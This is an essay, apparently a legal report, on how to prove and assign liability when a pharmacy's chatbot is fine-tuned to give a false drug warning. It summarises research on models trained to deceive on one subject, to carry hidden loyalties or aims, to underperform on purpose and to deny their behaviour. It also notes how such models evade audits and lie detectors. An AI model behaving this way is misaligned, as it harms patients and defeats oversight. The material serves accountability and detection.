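Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it trains on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose the pharmacy's base model has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

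6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

A third of this is 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The contractor fine-tunes the model on 1,500 examples of 100 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 450,000 tokens:

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (4.5 × 10<sup>5</sup>) ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations

The fine-tuning therefore uses about eleven million times less computation than the threshold. To reach the threshold, the contractor would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, or 50 billion examples of this length. Training on a million documents of 1,000 tokens each would still fall short by a factor of 5,000.

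If a company that modifies a model neither knows nor can estimate how much computation went into the original, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> for others, as Freshfields explains. The lower threshold is about 180,000 times what the contractor needs. If the pharmacy instead puts the falsehood in a system prompt or filter, it uses no training computation.

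These numbers matter because 1,500 examples were enough in the Stuttgart experiment to make models mislead on a chosen subject. Computation is a reasonable measure of how much a modification changes a model's general abilities, but a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could in theory treat a smaller modification as significant, but it would have difficulty doing so here because the altered model keeps nearly all its abilities and is wrong about one drug.

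There are good reasons not to lower the threshold much. Many small companies and hobbyists fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and having to document each version would burden them considerably. Lowering the threshold would also achieve little. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that a company that passes the threshold has duties only for its own modification. The contractor would have to document its training and publish a summary of the training content, but the Act would still not require that content to be true.

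The rules differ if the original developer does the fine-tuning or has someone do it on its behalf. Orrick notes that the result then counts as the same model, however small the change. If DeepSeek retrained its own model to mislead on a new subject, its existing duties would still apply to the altered version.

### The duties that remain

The threshold does not reduce the pharmacy's duties, because they concern the assistant and not the model. The pharmacy must obey Article 5, tell customers that they are dealing with an AI and, if the assistant is a medical device, eventually follow the high-risk rules. It must also take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened that duty, which previously required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI sufficiently.

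The Act may impose no duty on the contractor that trained the assistant to lie, if it is neither the assistant's provider nor its deployer and the contractor's fine-tuning is far below the threshold. Consumer law, defamation law and ordinary liability for deliberate harm can still apply to the contractor.

The base model's developer has duties for its original model, but not for the contractor's changes to it. Article 5 may not apply to the developer either, because its bans cover AI systems, and a model released without a user interface or similar components is not yet a system under the Act. OpenAI and Google, however, also offer complete chatbots, which are systems. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in reasonable safeguards, exclude prohibited uses in their terms, and act when they learn that a particular customer is misusing the system.

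The Omnibus adds a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks this ban if it intended the system for that purpose. It also breaks the ban if it lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no "significant technical modification". The Act contains no such detail on deception. If a court took the same approach to deception, a developer could argue that retraining a model on false examples was a significant technical modification.

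The Act exempts systems that researchers build solely for scientific research, so the Stuttgart team could lawfully train its models to deceive. The Commission says that this exemption ends if someone puts the resulting system on the market. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover practices that Article 5 prohibits.

### No claim for damages

The Act gives victims no right to compensation. The customer who had the stroke could complain to an authority, and the authority could fine the pharmacy 35 million euros, but the customer would receive none of it. The Commission notes that other EU and national laws, including the new product liability rules, determine who must pay for the harm.

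A violation of the Act could still help the victim in court. Article 5 aims to prevent physical injury, among other things, so it is arguably one of the mandatory safety rules whose breach makes a court presume that a product is defective. In Germany, people can also claim damages when someone breaks a law meant to protect them individually, but the courts have not settled whether Article 5 is such a law.

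The Act also allows qualified consumer associations to bring collective actions against companies that violate it. An association could ask a court to stop the pharmacy's assistant from giving the false warning, without waiting for a national authority to act. To seek money for the patients, it would have to rely on a right to compensation in another law.

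## Proving that a chatbot was made to mislead

An investigation of the pharmacy's chatbot might begin with one customer's screenshot of the false warning. The screenshot does not show whether the chatbot gives everyone the same warning, what causes it to do so, or who at the pharmacy knew. The law and the remedy sought determine how much of this an investigator has to prove.

| Claim | What the investigator must show about the answers | What the company must have known |
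|---|---|---|
| German injunction under consumer law | One misleading answer connected with a sale | Nothing |
| FTC order under Section 5 | A claim likely to mislead customers on a point that matters to them | Nothing |
| FTC refunds under Section 19 | The same | What a reasonable person would have recognised as dishonest or fraudulent |
| EU product liability | An unsafe assistant that caused an injury | Nothing |
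| Ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act | A deceptive technique that distorts decisions and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm | Nothing, though foreseeability and precautions count |
| US defamation suit by a private person | A false, damaging statement about that person | In most states, what reasonable care would have revealed |
| US defamation suit by a public figure | The same | That the statement was false, unless the company was reckless about its truth |
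| FTC case against the contractor | The pharmacy's deception of its customers | That the pharmacy would use the assistant to deceive, or good reason to think so |

None of these claims formally requires a pattern of false answers, but a pattern is useful evidence because it is hard to explain by chance and suggests that the falsehood will recur. The cause of the falsehood matters partly because it helps identify whom to sue. A falsehood present in the base model points to its developer, while one that first appears after fine-tuning points to the pharmacy or the contractor.

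### Why a random audit finds nothing

Suppose a regulator asks a chatbot 1,000 random questions, and about one question in a thousand touches the chosen subject. Suppose also that the chatbot gives false answers at the rates Vaugrante and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, about 65% on the chosen subject and 3% on others.

Questions on the subject: 1,000 × 0.001 = 1

False answers on the subject: 1 × 0.65 = 0.65

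False answers on everything else: 999 × 0.03 ≈ 30

An honest chatbot with a 3% error rate would give about 30 false answers to 1,000 questions, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by five. There is a 37% chance that none of the questions would touch the subject. A regulator who only counted errors would need roughly 300,000 questions before the extra errors stood out. A real audit would be noisier, because the Stuttgart rates leave out questions that the unaltered model got wrong.

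If the regulator instead asks 50 questions on the subject, the deceptive chatbot would give about 32 false answers and the honest one about 1.5. Fifty questions are therefore enough to tell the two apart, but only someone who already suspects deception on that subject would know to ask them.

Customers will not often raise the suspicion that a chatbot was made to mislead them. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias even when the chatbot had no instruction to hide its intent. But people failed to identify the sponsored books mainly because they noticed nothing, so the few customers who do complain may well name the right product. A lead could also come from an employee of the contractor, or from a doctor whose patients keep stopping the same drug.

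A regulator can search without a lead if the list of possible subjects is short, as it is for a pharmacy's chatbot but not for a general one. Suppose the pharmacy sells 2,000 drugs. A program can ask ten questions about each, or 20,000 in all. At the same rates, the regulator would have a 90% chance of getting at least five false answers about the generic, and about a 1% chance of getting that many about any other drug. These figures assume that ordinary errors fall at random. In practice, errors probably cluster on drugs the model handles poorly, so a cluster justifies further investigation but does not prove a plan.

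Asking who would benefit also helps. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. The models did so about 70% of the time when this condition was met. Auditors who relied on conversation alone found nothing, even when they knew the condition. When they knew the politician's name, their best technique was to ask directly, which worked in at most 17% of attempts. Commercial deception should be easier to find in this respect, since the seller is the obvious beneficiary.

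### What conversations alone can show

A chatbot's suspicious answers do not show whether anyone planned them. *ASSERT* (2026), which describes a method for auditing generative AI, defines deception as a material misrepresentation in a conversation, without requiring intent, because a transcript cannot establish it.

*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how serious this limit is. The researchers had 15 models play company assistants and collected 619,600 replies to customers choosing between two options. In one scenario, a customer who is short of money asks an airline's assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

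The researchers then trained classifiers on the replies. The best one was 83% accurate at recognising sales pressure that exploited the customer's situation. Such pressure does not prove that the company ordered it, because the open-weight models promoted the same option in 13.9% of replies without any instruction. When the model was simply told to sell, classifiers could usually identify whether a sales push came from that instruction, scoring about 95% on a scale where 50% means guessing. When the model was also told to hide the goal and sound neutral, they scored only 61% on the kinds of model they had trained on and 53% on unfamiliar commercial ones. Two people who tried the task on a small sample got 56% and 66% right.

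Adding examples of hidden goals to the training raised the figure from 53% to 84%. That is reliable enough to choose which companies to investigate, but not to prove that a particular company gave a particular instruction.

### Comparing the assistant with its base model

An investigator with access to the assistant and its base model can put the same questions to both. The Stuttgart researchers built this comparison into their definition of a deceptive answer. If the base model calls the generic safe in 49 of 50 answers and the assistant calls it unsafe in 32 of 50, the falsehood almost certainly entered after the developer released the base model. Running the assistant again without its system prompt and filters would show whether the fine-tuning alone produces the warning.

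Some newer methods try to identify which subject a chatbot was fine-tuned on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of fine-tuned models and their base models on random web text. The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. An AI agent given these clues was over 30 times better at identifying details of the training than one that could only question the models. But mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. A contractor who hides a few hundred false examples among many correct ones may similarly weaken them.

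Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with such mixtures. Their method compares the scores the two models give to each possible next word and lists the words whose scores fine-tuning most often raised. On models with planted biases, the lists contained words related to more than a third of the biases, before anyone asked a targeted question. If the generic's name appeared on such a list for the pharmacy's assistant, the investigator would know to ask about that drug.

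These comparisons show that training changed the model, but not what the training was meant to do. The training examples and instructions are usually better evidence of purpose, because someone wrote or approved them. If the contractor used the Stuttgart proportions, a fifth of the examples would be misleading, and a random sample of 20 would include at least one misleading example 99% of the time.

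Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate samples of 100 training conversations for signs of concern. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These numbers are tiny, and encouragement of violence is easier to recognise than a false drug warning, which resembles ordinary medical caution, so someone would have to check the medical claims in the pharmacy's examples.

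### Blind audits for hidden aims

Researchers have also tested whether auditors can find a model's hidden aim. Marks and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its aim. The three teams that had its training data and its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, found the aim. The fourth team could only converse with the model and failed. One exercise with four teams can't show how much each kind of access helped, but it suggests that a court's expert should ask for access to more than the chatbot's conversations, such as its weights and training data.

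*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and could make ten guesses. With ordinary chat, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second model to write many different texts for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for examining a model's internals did less well.

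The investigating agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. It did worst, at 22.2% on average, with models trained on example conversations and then trained not to confess by the stronger of two methods. A contractor would probably also train a deceptive assistant on examples. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so stronger agents may do better now.

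Deliberate mistakes on chosen tasks can be even harder to find. Kocher and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which were trained to underperform on particular tests. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Lie detectors for language models can't yet reliably prove that a chatbot was made to mislead. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors that use a model's internal signals or word probabilities. These were typically 81–85% accurate on models instructed to lie, but 50–65% accurate on models trained to lie (guessing gives 50%). Reading the trained models' written reasoning worked better, at 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

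The claims in the table depend on what the pharmacy and its contractor knew, not on what the model believes. Even if fine-tuning teaches the model to treat the drug warning as true, patients would be just as misled.

### Why a chatbot's confession is weak evidence

Starbuck's suit against Google relied partly on Gemini's statement that its errors about him were deliberate. Adams refused to disregard that statement before the parties had exchanged evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) calls such statements red herrings, because a chatbot's factual claims are neither admissions by its maker nor evidence that they are true. This is compatible with the German ruling on the beauty clinic, because a chatbot's answer can be the company's own statement to a customer and still be a poor record of what its managers decided.

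Experiments support the sceptical view. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) directly altered models' internal activity and checked whether the models' descriptions of their own state reflected the change. They sometimes did, but usually didn't.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on whether models can report accurately on themselves mixed. In one study, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, models' judgments about language matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. When researchers planted hints about the answer in a question, models used the hints, but their written reasoning mentioned them in only a minority of cases.

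Even with perfect introspection, a model could not report why an executive ordered a change unless its training data or instructions contained the reason. It also normally cannot count the users who received a false answer.

A chatbot's denial is weak evidence that it was not made to mislead. One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained reasoned that the user was female, then told the user it had no information about their gender. Confessions can also be false. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a technique meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have.

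A chatbot's confession can still be a useful lead. If the pharmacy's assistant repeats the same hidden instruction word for word in many separate conversations, an investigator can compare that text with the system prompt.

### Obtaining documents and logs

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery, if the demand is proportionate to the case. A claimant often has to defeat a motion to dismiss first, which requires a plausible claim before seeing any internal evidence. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony without suing first, and can ask a court to enforce the demand if the company refuses.

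Courts sometimes order companies to produce chatbot conversations in very large numbers. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other news organisations, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI on November 7, 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. OpenAI had proposed instead to search for conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Wang refused to reconsider in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders.

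Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the privacy safeguards: the 20 million logs were a sample from tens of billions, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use them. Conversations that did not involve the plaintiffs' work could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair-use defence.

In a deception case, unrelated conversations would matter because they would show how accurate the assistant is on other subjects. If one conversation in a thousand touched the chosen subject, 20 million logs would contain about 20,000 examples. A claimant who already suspected that the generic drug was the chosen subject would need far fewer logs. Searching for the drug's name would cost less than producing all 20 million and would protect more people's privacy.

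Logs and models can disappear before anyone asks for them. In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If it fails to take reasonable steps and loses irreplaceable electronic evidence, the judge may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge may also tell a jury to presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to that party, but only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reports that the news organisations also wanted sanctions against OpenAI and the recovery of possibly millions of deleted chats.

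The stroke victim's lawyer should write to the pharmacy early and list the evidence it must keep, including the altered model, the training examples, every version of the system prompt and all messages to the contractor. The pharmacy should stop the false warning at once but keep a copy of the model that gave it. In an EU product liability case, the court must presume a defect if the pharmacy withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.

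### When the deployer has only an interface

Suppose the pharmacy had instead fine-tuned a commercial model through its developer's online service, as the Stuttgart researchers did. The pharmacy would have the examples it uploaded, its system prompt and perhaps the logs, but the developer would hold the weights of both the original and the altered model. In discovery, a party must produce only what it possesses or controls, so the claimant would have to seek the weights by serving the developer with a subpoena, a legally binding demand that can be made of someone outside the lawsuit.

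The developer would probably object that its weights are a valuable secret. The claimant could then ask it to put 50 questions about the generic to both models, or to supply the word scores that Diff Mining needs. Neither would require handing over the weights. Delay may be a bigger obstacle, because developers retire old models, and outsiders then can't repeat the comparison unless the developer has kept both versions and agrees to run them.

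The open-weight model behind the pharmacy's assistant is easier to investigate because anyone can keep a copy of the original. The investigator would still need to get the altered version from the pharmacy, the contractor or the cloud company.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require businesses to register the commercial goals they give their assistants. The pharmacy would be unlikely to register a plan to lie about a drug, but a missing or false entry would be useful evidence against it.

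### Separating intent from accident

Tests may prove that fine-tuning made the assistant call the generic drug unsafe, but the contractor might have relied on an outdated safety notice. Another AI model might have made a mistake about the drug when writing the training examples, or a rival might have paid for sabotage. Errors that all lean the same way do not rule out these explanations, since a single bad source would also push every answer in one direction.

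The investigator could test these explanations by asking the chatbot the same questions about similar drugs, only some of which compete with the pharmacy's supplement. If the chatbot gives false warnings only about the competing drugs, and recommends the supplement after each warning, an accident becomes much less likely. Sabotage by a rival supplement maker would also be an odd explanation, because the pharmacy would gain the sales.

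The pharmacy's written order to the contractor would be the best proof that the chatbot was made to mislead. An invoice for examples about one drug or a report on how many customers switched would also help. Adams lists circumstantial evidence that can support actual malice, including a motive to defame, a story so improbable that only a reckless person would circulate it, and a refusal to acknowledge a known error.

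A company can also learn later that its chatbot is misleading people. Suppose the generic's maker sends the pharmacy 50 test answers and a medicines regulator's findings on the drug, and the pharmacy's managers read them but leave the assistant unchanged. Even if the original error was an accident, the managers would know that every later warning was false.

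## Dividing responsibility between fine-tuner, host, deployer and base-model provider

Even when an investigation shows where a false warning came from, whoever planted it may have disappeared or have no money. The stroke victim will then look to the other companies behind the assistant, and their chances depend mainly on which of these things happened:

- The pharmacy ordered the warning, as in the original case.
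- The contractor planted it secretly, because a rival drug maker paid for it.
- The warning was already in the base model when its developer released it.
- An anonymous person retrained a model to give the warning and uploaded it to a distribution site, where the pharmacy found it.

### When a business answers for its contractor

Anyone who orders a wrong is as liable for it as the person who carries it out, so a pharmacy that wants its chatbot to lie is still liable if it hires someone else to write the training examples. Liability is harder to assign when the contractor secretly sabotages the chatbot. In American law, employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers did nothing wrong themselves. This rule, called vicarious liability, generally does not extend to independent contractors, because a business has much less control over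 how they work.

Courts make exceptions, including for apparent authority, where a business leads outsiders to believe that someone is acting for it. The Supreme Court applied this in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society wrote safety codes for boilers, and one of its committees included an executive of a company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device. The executive helped produce a letter in the society's name suggesting that a new competitor's device was unsafe, and the company's salespeople used it against the competitor. The Court held the society liable under antitrust law, whether or not it had approved the letter or gained from it.

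In the pharmacy's case too, a rival has used a trusted name to spread a false safety warning. But the society had appointed the people behind the letter, while the pharmacy's customers deal with a program and don't know that the contractor exists. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit, in an August 2026 ruling on hacking law, called Perplexity's AI assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". A court that took the same view of the pharmacy's assistant would not need agency law. It could treat the warning as the pharmacy's own statement, as the Hamm court did with the beauty clinic's chatbot, and then ask whether the pharmacy had been careless.

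German contract law is stricter. A business is responsible for the fault of anyone it uses to perform its duties to a customer, including an independent contractor. If this rule applies, the contractor's intent counts as the pharmacy's, and the customer who overpaid could claim the 40 euros from the pharmacy even though it did nothing wrong itself. The pharmacy would object that it hired the contractor to build an assistant and that sabotage was outside that task. German courts often reject this kind of objection when the wrongdoing is closely connected with the assigned task.

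### Knowing help and routine service

The leading American case on aiding and abetting is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal anti-terrorism statute. They argued that the companies had helped the group by letting it use their platforms and recommending its posts.

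The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had treated the group like any other user, and their algorithms had recommended its posts in the same way as everyone else's. Aiding and abetting required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The Court said that courts should weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant who gave little help is liable only if there is strong evidence that it knowingly took part. State courts need not follow *Taamneh* when they apply state law, but it draws on the same older cases they use.

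The contractor that carries out the pharmacy's order meets this test for liability, because it knows exactly what the lie is for and does most of the work. The cloud company is in a similar position to Twitter. Even a letter alerting it to the false warning might not make it liable for aiding and abetting, since the relatives in *Taamneh* had also alleged that the companies knew about the terrorist accounts, and their claim still failed. The FTC's test for suppliers is easier to meet, because it also covers those who only have reason to know how a customer will use their product.

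The Court left open the possibility that a supplier is liable if it provides a routine service in an unusual way or sells especially dangerous goods. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company had sold thousands of morphine tablets a month to a doctor in a small South Carolina town. A cloud company that helped the pharmacy hide the warning from inspectors might be liable on this basis.

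In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Court applied similar reasoning to manufacturers. Mexico had sued American gunmakers for continuing to supply dealers despite knowing that some sold to traffickers. The Court rejected the claim because Mexico had not plausibly shown that the gunmakers took part in those sales or wanted them to happen. The developer of an open-weight model likewise knows that some people will retrain it to deceive, but that general knowledge would probably not make the developer an accomplice of this pharmacy.

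### A falsehood in the base model

A developer that planted the warning before releasing the model can be liable for its own lie, even though it never spoke to a patient. In *Langridge v. Levy*, an English case from 1837, a seller lied to a man about who had made a gun and how good it was. The gun burst in the hand of the buyer's son. The son recovered damages because the seller had known he would use it. American courts similarly allow a claim over a lie that the speaker expects the listener to pass on. A developer that trains a model to disparage a drug and supplies it to businesses for use with customers surely expects those businesses to pass the lie on.

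It is difficult to prove that the deception was planned. If the warning had come from too many copies of an outdated safety notice in the training text, the developer would not have committed fraud. The stroke victim would then have to argue that the base model was a defective component, which is possible under both American and EU law. In the EU, an importer or authorised representative can also be liable when the manufacturer is based outside the EU, but a model that people download from a foreign website may have neither.

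The contractor might escape liability if it had added only honest examples about delivery times and opening hours. But perhaps it should have noticed the warning, especially if it had promised to test the assistant's medical answers. A cloud company that only rented out servers would have its usual defence. A host that selects models and offers them in its own catalogue is more exposed to liability, because it chose the models and could test them first. No court appears to have decided how much testing such a host owes its customers' customers.

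A deployer's responsibility also depends on what is publicly known about the model. Researchers have documented DeepSeek's slant on Chinese politics so thoroughly that a company using its models for a news service could hardly claim it had no reason to check. The pharmacy could make that claim more plausibly, because nobody had published anything about its blood-pressure drug.

### Testing a model from an unknown source

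A pharmacy that adopts an anonymous stranger's model takes an obvious risk. American courts often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is reasonable, roughly, if

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

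Suppose the pharmacy asks the model ten questions about each of its 2,000 drugs. At one cent an answer, this costs $200. A program flags suspicious answers, and a pharmacist spends 20 hours checking them at $60 an hour, which brings the total to $1,400. If a stroke costs the victim $1 million, the test is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of causing one by at least 0.14 percentage points. A pharmacy that skips the test will struggle to show that it was careful. Juries don't usually do this arithmetic, and nobody knows the true probability, but the test costs so little that the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure.

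Under the same calculation, a business is excused if it could not have found the falsehood at reasonable cost. Testing with all 20,000 questions could fail to reveal a hidden warning that appears only when a patient mentions having taken the drug for years. The owner of a general chatbot can't test every subject, but it could test those on which a wrong answer might kill someone. A business should test more when it has less reason to trust its source.

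The stroke victim may try to find the uploader. American plaintiffs can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the site to hand over account details. Courts often require some evidence for the claim first, because people have a right to speak anonymously. The details might lead only to a disposable email address.

If the uploader never appears, the victim's award depends on how the state divides liability. Suppose the victim has $1 million in lost earnings and medical costs, and the jury adds $1 million for pain and suffering. The jury assigns 25% of the responsibility to the pharmacy for its carelessness and 75% to the uploader for lying.

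| Rule | What the pharmacy pays |
|---|---|
| Each defendant owes the full amount | $2,000,000 |
| Full financial losses, but only its own share of pain and suffering (California) | $1,000,000 + 25% × $1,000,000 = $1,250,000 |
| Each defendant owes only its own share | 25% × $2,000,000 = $500,000 |

States also disagree about whether a careless defendant may reduce its share of liability by pointing to a deliberate wrongdoer. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California court let a bar do so after an attack in its parking lot. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's highest court refused to let a shop do so after a shooting outside, because the shop should have protected customers against that kind of crime. A Florida judge could apply the same reasoning to a pharmacy that should have tested its assistant for false medical advice. Under the EU's new product liability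 directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, so the pharmacy would have to pay for the whole injury.

### The four variants compared

In this table, "case" means a court has decided a comparable dispute, and "argument" means a lawyer would have to extend existing rules. None of the cases concerned a chatbot deliberately made to lie.

| Who planted the warning | Pharmacy | Fine-tuner | Host | Base-model provider |
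|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy, through its contractor | Liable for its own lie (case) | Liable for knowing help (argument) | Not liable for routine service (case) | Not liable for a later change (case) |
| The contractor, secretly | Injunction in Germany (case); damages for injury in the EU, or in the US if careless (argument) | Liable for a lie it expected others to repeat (case) | Not liable for routine service (case) | Not liable for a later change (case) |
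| The base model's developer | Injunction in Germany (case); damages for injury in the EU, or in the US if careless (argument) | Liable only if it should have noticed (argument) | Not liable for renting out servers (case); unclear if it selected the model (argument) | Liable for a lie it expected others to repeat (case) |
| An anonymous uploader | Injunction in Germany (case); damages for injury in the EU, or in the US if careless (argument) | Liable for a lie it expected others to repeat, but hard to find (case) | Distribution site probably immune in the US (argument) | Not liable for a later change (case) |

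The pharmacy is the only company that faces some liability in every row. This helps victims, who usually know only the pharmacy's name. It can be hard on a careful pharmacy, particularly in the EU, where it may have to pay for a stroke that an anonymous stranger caused. In the United States, the victim could bear the loss instead. If a court declined to treat the assistant as a product and found that the pharmacy had tested it properly, only the stranger would be liable for the stroke, and nobody could find them.

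Small financial losses are a second gap. A pharmacy that did not know about the warning has still sold supplements because of it, and product liability does not cover the overcharge. American contract law may let a customer cancel a purchase made because of a false statement on an important point, even if the seller believed it. But the customer would normally have to return the supplement, and few people would do this for 40 euros even if they learned the statement was false. A regulator could ask the pharmacy to offer refunds, but it would have less reason to pursue a company that had also been deceived.

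The widest gap is for falsehoods that aren't used to sell anything, because rules for sharing liability among companies can't help when no company is liable. If a developer trains a model to say that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist, investigators might trace the decision to one named manager and still find no law that gives the misled reader a claim.

### What contracts change

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, has drafted a model state law on product liability for AI. In the draft's findings, the institute asserts that leading developers routinely disclaim liability in their contracts with other businesses and shift it to those businesses. The claim does not come from a survey, but several well-known contracts fit it.

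Meta's December 2024 licence for Llama 3.3, one of the models in the Stuttgart study, forbids using the model to intentionally deceive others. Meta gives no warranty, excludes most of its liability and requires users to cover third-party claims against Meta over their use of the model. The Apache 2.0 licence, under which Alibaba has released many Qwen models, does not ban deception. It also disclaims warranties and most liability, except where the law requires otherwise, for instance for deliberate acts.

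Paying customers may be able to recover a little more from a base-model provider. Under OpenAI's November 2023 business terms, each side's liability was generally limited to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI promised to defend customers against claims that its services infringed intellectual property, while customers had to cover claims about the applications they built. A pharmacy that paid $24,000 a year under such terms and lost a $500,000 lawsuit over an error in the base model could recover less than 5% of that sum from the provider. The limit might not hold if the provider had planted the error on purpose. Courts are generally unwilling to enforce a clause that protects someone from their own fraud, and German law does not let a party exclude in advance its liability for its own deliberate acts.

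These contracts determine who bears the loss after the stroke victim has been paid. They do not bind the victim, who never signed them, and the EU directive forbids manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people. A company that has paid more than its share can usually seek contribution from the others, meaning repayment of their shares, though an indemnity clause can change how the loss is divided. Many American states deny contribution to a company that caused the injury deliberately. A pharmacy that ordered the lie could therefore be left to pay everything, even if the contractor was equally to blame.

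An innocent pharmacy should be able to recover its whole loss from a contractor that sabotaged its chatbot, but only if the contractor has the money. Insurance may not help, because policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongs. The EU directive also lets a manufacturer agree in advance not to seek repayment from a very small software supplier for a defective component. The rule is meant to help start-ups find customers, but a pharmacy hiring one to train a medical assistant should first check the contract for such a waiver.

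A free distribution site is unlikely to promise anything about the files its users upload. If its terms forbid deceptive models, it can delete the anonymous uploader's file, which protects pharmacies that haven't yet installed the model. A pharmacy that has already installed it probably can't expect compensation from the site, having paid nothing for the file.

### AB 316 and the bills in Congress

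California's AB 316 bars defendants in lawsuits there from arguing that the machine is to blame. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, and it became law in October 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, an analysis of an earlier version, lists labour unions among the supporters and the industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce among the opponents.

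California's AB 316 added Civil Code section 1714.46, whose words "developed, modified, or used" cover the base-model provider, the contractor and the pharmacy. The cloud company might dispute that it "used" the assistant. AB 316 does not make any of them liable, and it leaves their other defences intact. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban narrow but targeted.

AB 316 will probably matter more for accidents than for selective deception, in which a person has by definition chosen to mislead. It would stop a pharmacy that could not explain its assistant's warning from arguing that the model had acted autonomously. But once the pharmacy had evidence of an anonymous uploader, it could blame that person, because the statute preserves arguments about other people's fault. The stroke victim could therefore overcome the autonomy defence and still collect only part of the award.

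The FTC's chairman similarly said in September 2026 that human operators are accountable for "rogue" AI (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). A court could not determine from that position which of several human operators should pay.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal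 "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to adopt stronger rules.

The word "unintended" makes the clause hard to apply to selective deception. The clause seems to be meant for a model that does something nobody wanted, such as breaking into another company's computers. The pharmacy and its contractor intended the false warning, but the base model's developer did not, so the stroke victim might argue that the warning was unintended from the developer's point of view. The developer would reply that the clause does not cover a retrained model doing what the pharmacy wanted. The developer has the stronger argument, unless the final text says otherwise. The bill also concerns frontier models, and the pharmacy's base model may not be one.

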